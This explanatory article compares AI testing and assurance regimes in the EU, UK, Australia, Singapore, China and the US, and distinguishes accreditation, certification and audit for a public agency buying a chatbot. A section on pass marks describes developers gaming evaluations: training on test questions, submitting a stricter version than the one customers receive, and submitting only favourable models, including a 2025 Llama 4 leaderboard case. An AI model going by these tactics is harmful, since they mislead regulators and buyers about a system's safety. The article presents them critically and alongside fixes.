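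The EU has separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models inside them. The provider of a "high-risk" system will have to assess whether the system conforms to the AI Act before selling it, but these duties don't apply yet. A chatbot that only explains the grant rules would probably not be high-risk, but software that decides who qualifies for an essential public benefit generally would be. The provider would normally assess such software itself, so a CE mark would not mean that an outsider had tested it.

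Duties for general-purpose models have been in force since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

In Singapore, developers can run the government's free software and decide for themselves what to publish. A good result may impress a customer, but it isn't a licence.

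The UK guide is "not a checklist or a rigid standard". It recommends that teams match the depth of testing to the possible harm and retest when a model, its data or the surrounding software changes. Senior officials then decide whether to go ahead. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is also voluntary, though the government wants it to contribute to an international standard.

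Australia uses firmer language. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 28*, agencies "must" test safety measures, including with harmful inputs, and test reliability over an extended period. They "should" also run red-team tests, in which people try to break the system's security and privacy protections. An agency could therefore meet every "must" without a red-team test. Skipping it seems unwise if the system holds personal data.

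### What the EU code demands of a test

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. By September 2026, 21 organisations had signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not listed as signatories. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that opts out of a chapter cannot use the code to show compliance on that subject.

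The safety chapter applies to the most advanced models. It has no standard list of questions. Instead, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets three requirements for the quality of a test:

- *Internal validity* means that the result is as accurate as possible under the test conditions. Developers can support it with large enough samples, repeated runs, inspection of transcripts and measures to keep test data out of training.
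- *External validity* means, as before, that the result holds outside the test. Developers can describe how the test environment differs from real use.
- *Reproducibility* means that the same data, code and conditions give consistent results. Developers can have outsiders repeat the test, or give the materials securely to the EU's AI Office.

These examples are options, and some are easier than others. A developer could describe in detail how a simulated company differs from a real one, but the differences might make the result useless. A regulator would have to judge whether the description supports the claim. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) gives more practical advice for each stage, from designing a test to documenting it.

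The code also requires testers to try at least as hard to bring out a model's abilities as the criminals they are worried about would. It gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most tests. A one-afternoon test of a model with all its filters running would be hard to defend under these terms.

Developers normally also have to use qualified outside evaluators who do not depend on them financially. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' test questions without permission, which should help keep the questions out of the next model's training data. One exception is that a developer can go ahead without outside evaluators if it searched for suitable ones and found none, but it then has to allow for the extra uncertainty.

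The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. Its scores on suitable capability benchmarks must be at most negligibly higher than the reference model's. The developer must also have no reason to expect a new route to serious harm, and there must be no known design change that would materially increase the risk. This assurance argument no longer holds if the reference model later loses its status, and the developer then has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

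There is no common pass mark. Developers write their own criteria for acceptable risk and decide whether their models meet them, though the AI Office receives their reports. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online edition, reproduces the drafters' warning that following the code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act.

China's standard and the EU code have nearly opposite weaknesses. The Chinese standard gives assessors exact numbers but lets them choose easy questions, while the EU code requires developers to meet a demanding description of a good test but lets them choose how much risk to accept.

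### Accreditation, certification and audit

A supplier may offer the housing agency a certificate or a report from an accredited laboratory. These sound similar, but they support different claims.

*Accreditation* means that a body such as UKAS in Britain has assessed the laboratory, usually against the international standard ISO/IEC 17025, and found it competent to run particular tests. This gives the agency more confidence in the laboratory's measurements, but it does not mean the chatbot passed. The laboratory may be accredited for network security tests and have no special competence in testing chatbots, so the agency should check which tests the accreditation covers.

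*Certification* is a statement that a product meets specified requirements. The certifier may use a laboratory's results, inspect how the company makes the product and return later to check that it still complies. A certificate's usefulness depends on what the requirements cover. If they cover refusals but not privacy, a certified chatbot can still leak tenants' records. Frequent model updates are a particular difficulty, because a certificate for March's version may not apply to April's.

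In an *audit*, someone examines records, practices or systems against stated criteria. The auditor might select 50 updates from the past year and check whether the supplier retested the chatbot after each one. This could reveal that the supplier ignored its own rules, which a test of the current chatbot would not show. But an audit of the records could find nothing wrong if the supplier consistently followed a bad procedure, such as rerunning the same ten easy questions after every update.

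The agency might want an accredited laboratory to test the chatbot for leaks and an auditor to check the supplier's updates. Product certification would help most if many agencies bought the same chatbot and used it in the same way.

### What a pass mark rewards

Suppose a chatbot needs 900 acceptable answers out of 1,000 to pass a test, and it gives 880. Of the 120 bad answers, 80 are crude generalisations about occupations and 40 are dangerous advice about medicines. The developer can pass by fixing 20 of the generalisations and leaving the medical advice alone, and has an incentive to do so if the generalisations are easier to fix.

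A developer might train on the test questions. The developer also has little reason to aim for 99 per cent if 90 per cent brings the same permission. Separate minimum scores on tests for the most serious failures would help. Publishing the scores would also help, because buyers could then reward developers who did better.

Suppliers may also be tempted to submit a version that customers won't receive. A supplier might pass a content test using a chatbot with very strict filters, then relax them because customers complain about refusals. Something similar happened on a private leaderboard in April 2025, when Meta promoted the ranking of an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation. The version it released to the public ranked much lower. Testers can reduce this problem by obtaining the product as an ordinary customer would and recording the exact version and settings.

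A developer can't hide a poor score given by NIST's blind testing service, but because testing is voluntary, it can test several models privately and submit only the one it expects to do well, or submit none. A leaderboard of voluntary submissions may therefore make the whole industry look better than it is.

A supplier can also advertise a test as if it were approval. NIST warns that it does not "approve, recommend, or endorse any proprietary product" and that nobody should present its reports as endorsements. A company could still truthfully print "tested by NIST" on a brochure and let buyers wrongly assume that NIST approved the product. A buyer should ask what NIST measured, on which data and with what result.

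Chinese providers must display the filed or registered model's name and number prominently or on the product's details page. This lets users check whether a service has gone through the official process, but some will probably read the number as a promise that the service's answers are safe. Publishing the date and scope of the assessment beside the number would make that mistake less likely.

### Is a flawed minimum better than private tests?

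A shared minimum set of tests is most useful for small suppliers that would otherwise hardly test at all. It also gives buyers results from tests that the supplier did not entirely define. Regulators get something to check, which they wouldn't have if each company could describe its own private tests as adequate.

Outside tests can help strong developers too. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* argues that independent evaluations give a fuller picture of a model's capabilities and safeguards than developers may get on their own. The institute is not neutral, because it runs such evaluations, but the hijacking study with CAISI supports its argument. Government testers in that study found attacks that worked far more often than those in an existing public test. They did so by going beyond the standard attacks, so the study gives less support to the case for a fixed minimum.

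Requiring a minimum of testing doesn't necessarily make the results public. SemiAnalysis found no published safety results for most models from leading Chinese companies, although China requires providers to assess many public services. Some of those models may never have become public services, and others may have passed assessments that nobody published.

The more serious worry is that a required minimum could replace better tests. A company with 20 experienced testers might cut the team once passing a simple official test is enough to sell its product. Some fields have few outside experts, and requiring every developer to use them could lead to long queues or hurried work. It is hard to say how often either happens. Comparing serious incidents before and after a test became compulsory would help only if companies reported incidents the same way throughout. The EU code may eventually provide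 some of the data, because signatories agree to report serious incidents to the AI Office, including serious harm to someone's health within 15 days of learning that their model was involved.

On the present evidence, a shared minimum is probably worth having for suppliers who now test little, as long as it doesn't excuse the others from testing more. The housing agency could use this minimum to reject weak products at the start of a tender. It would then check the access controls and run a field trial with the remaining products before choosing.
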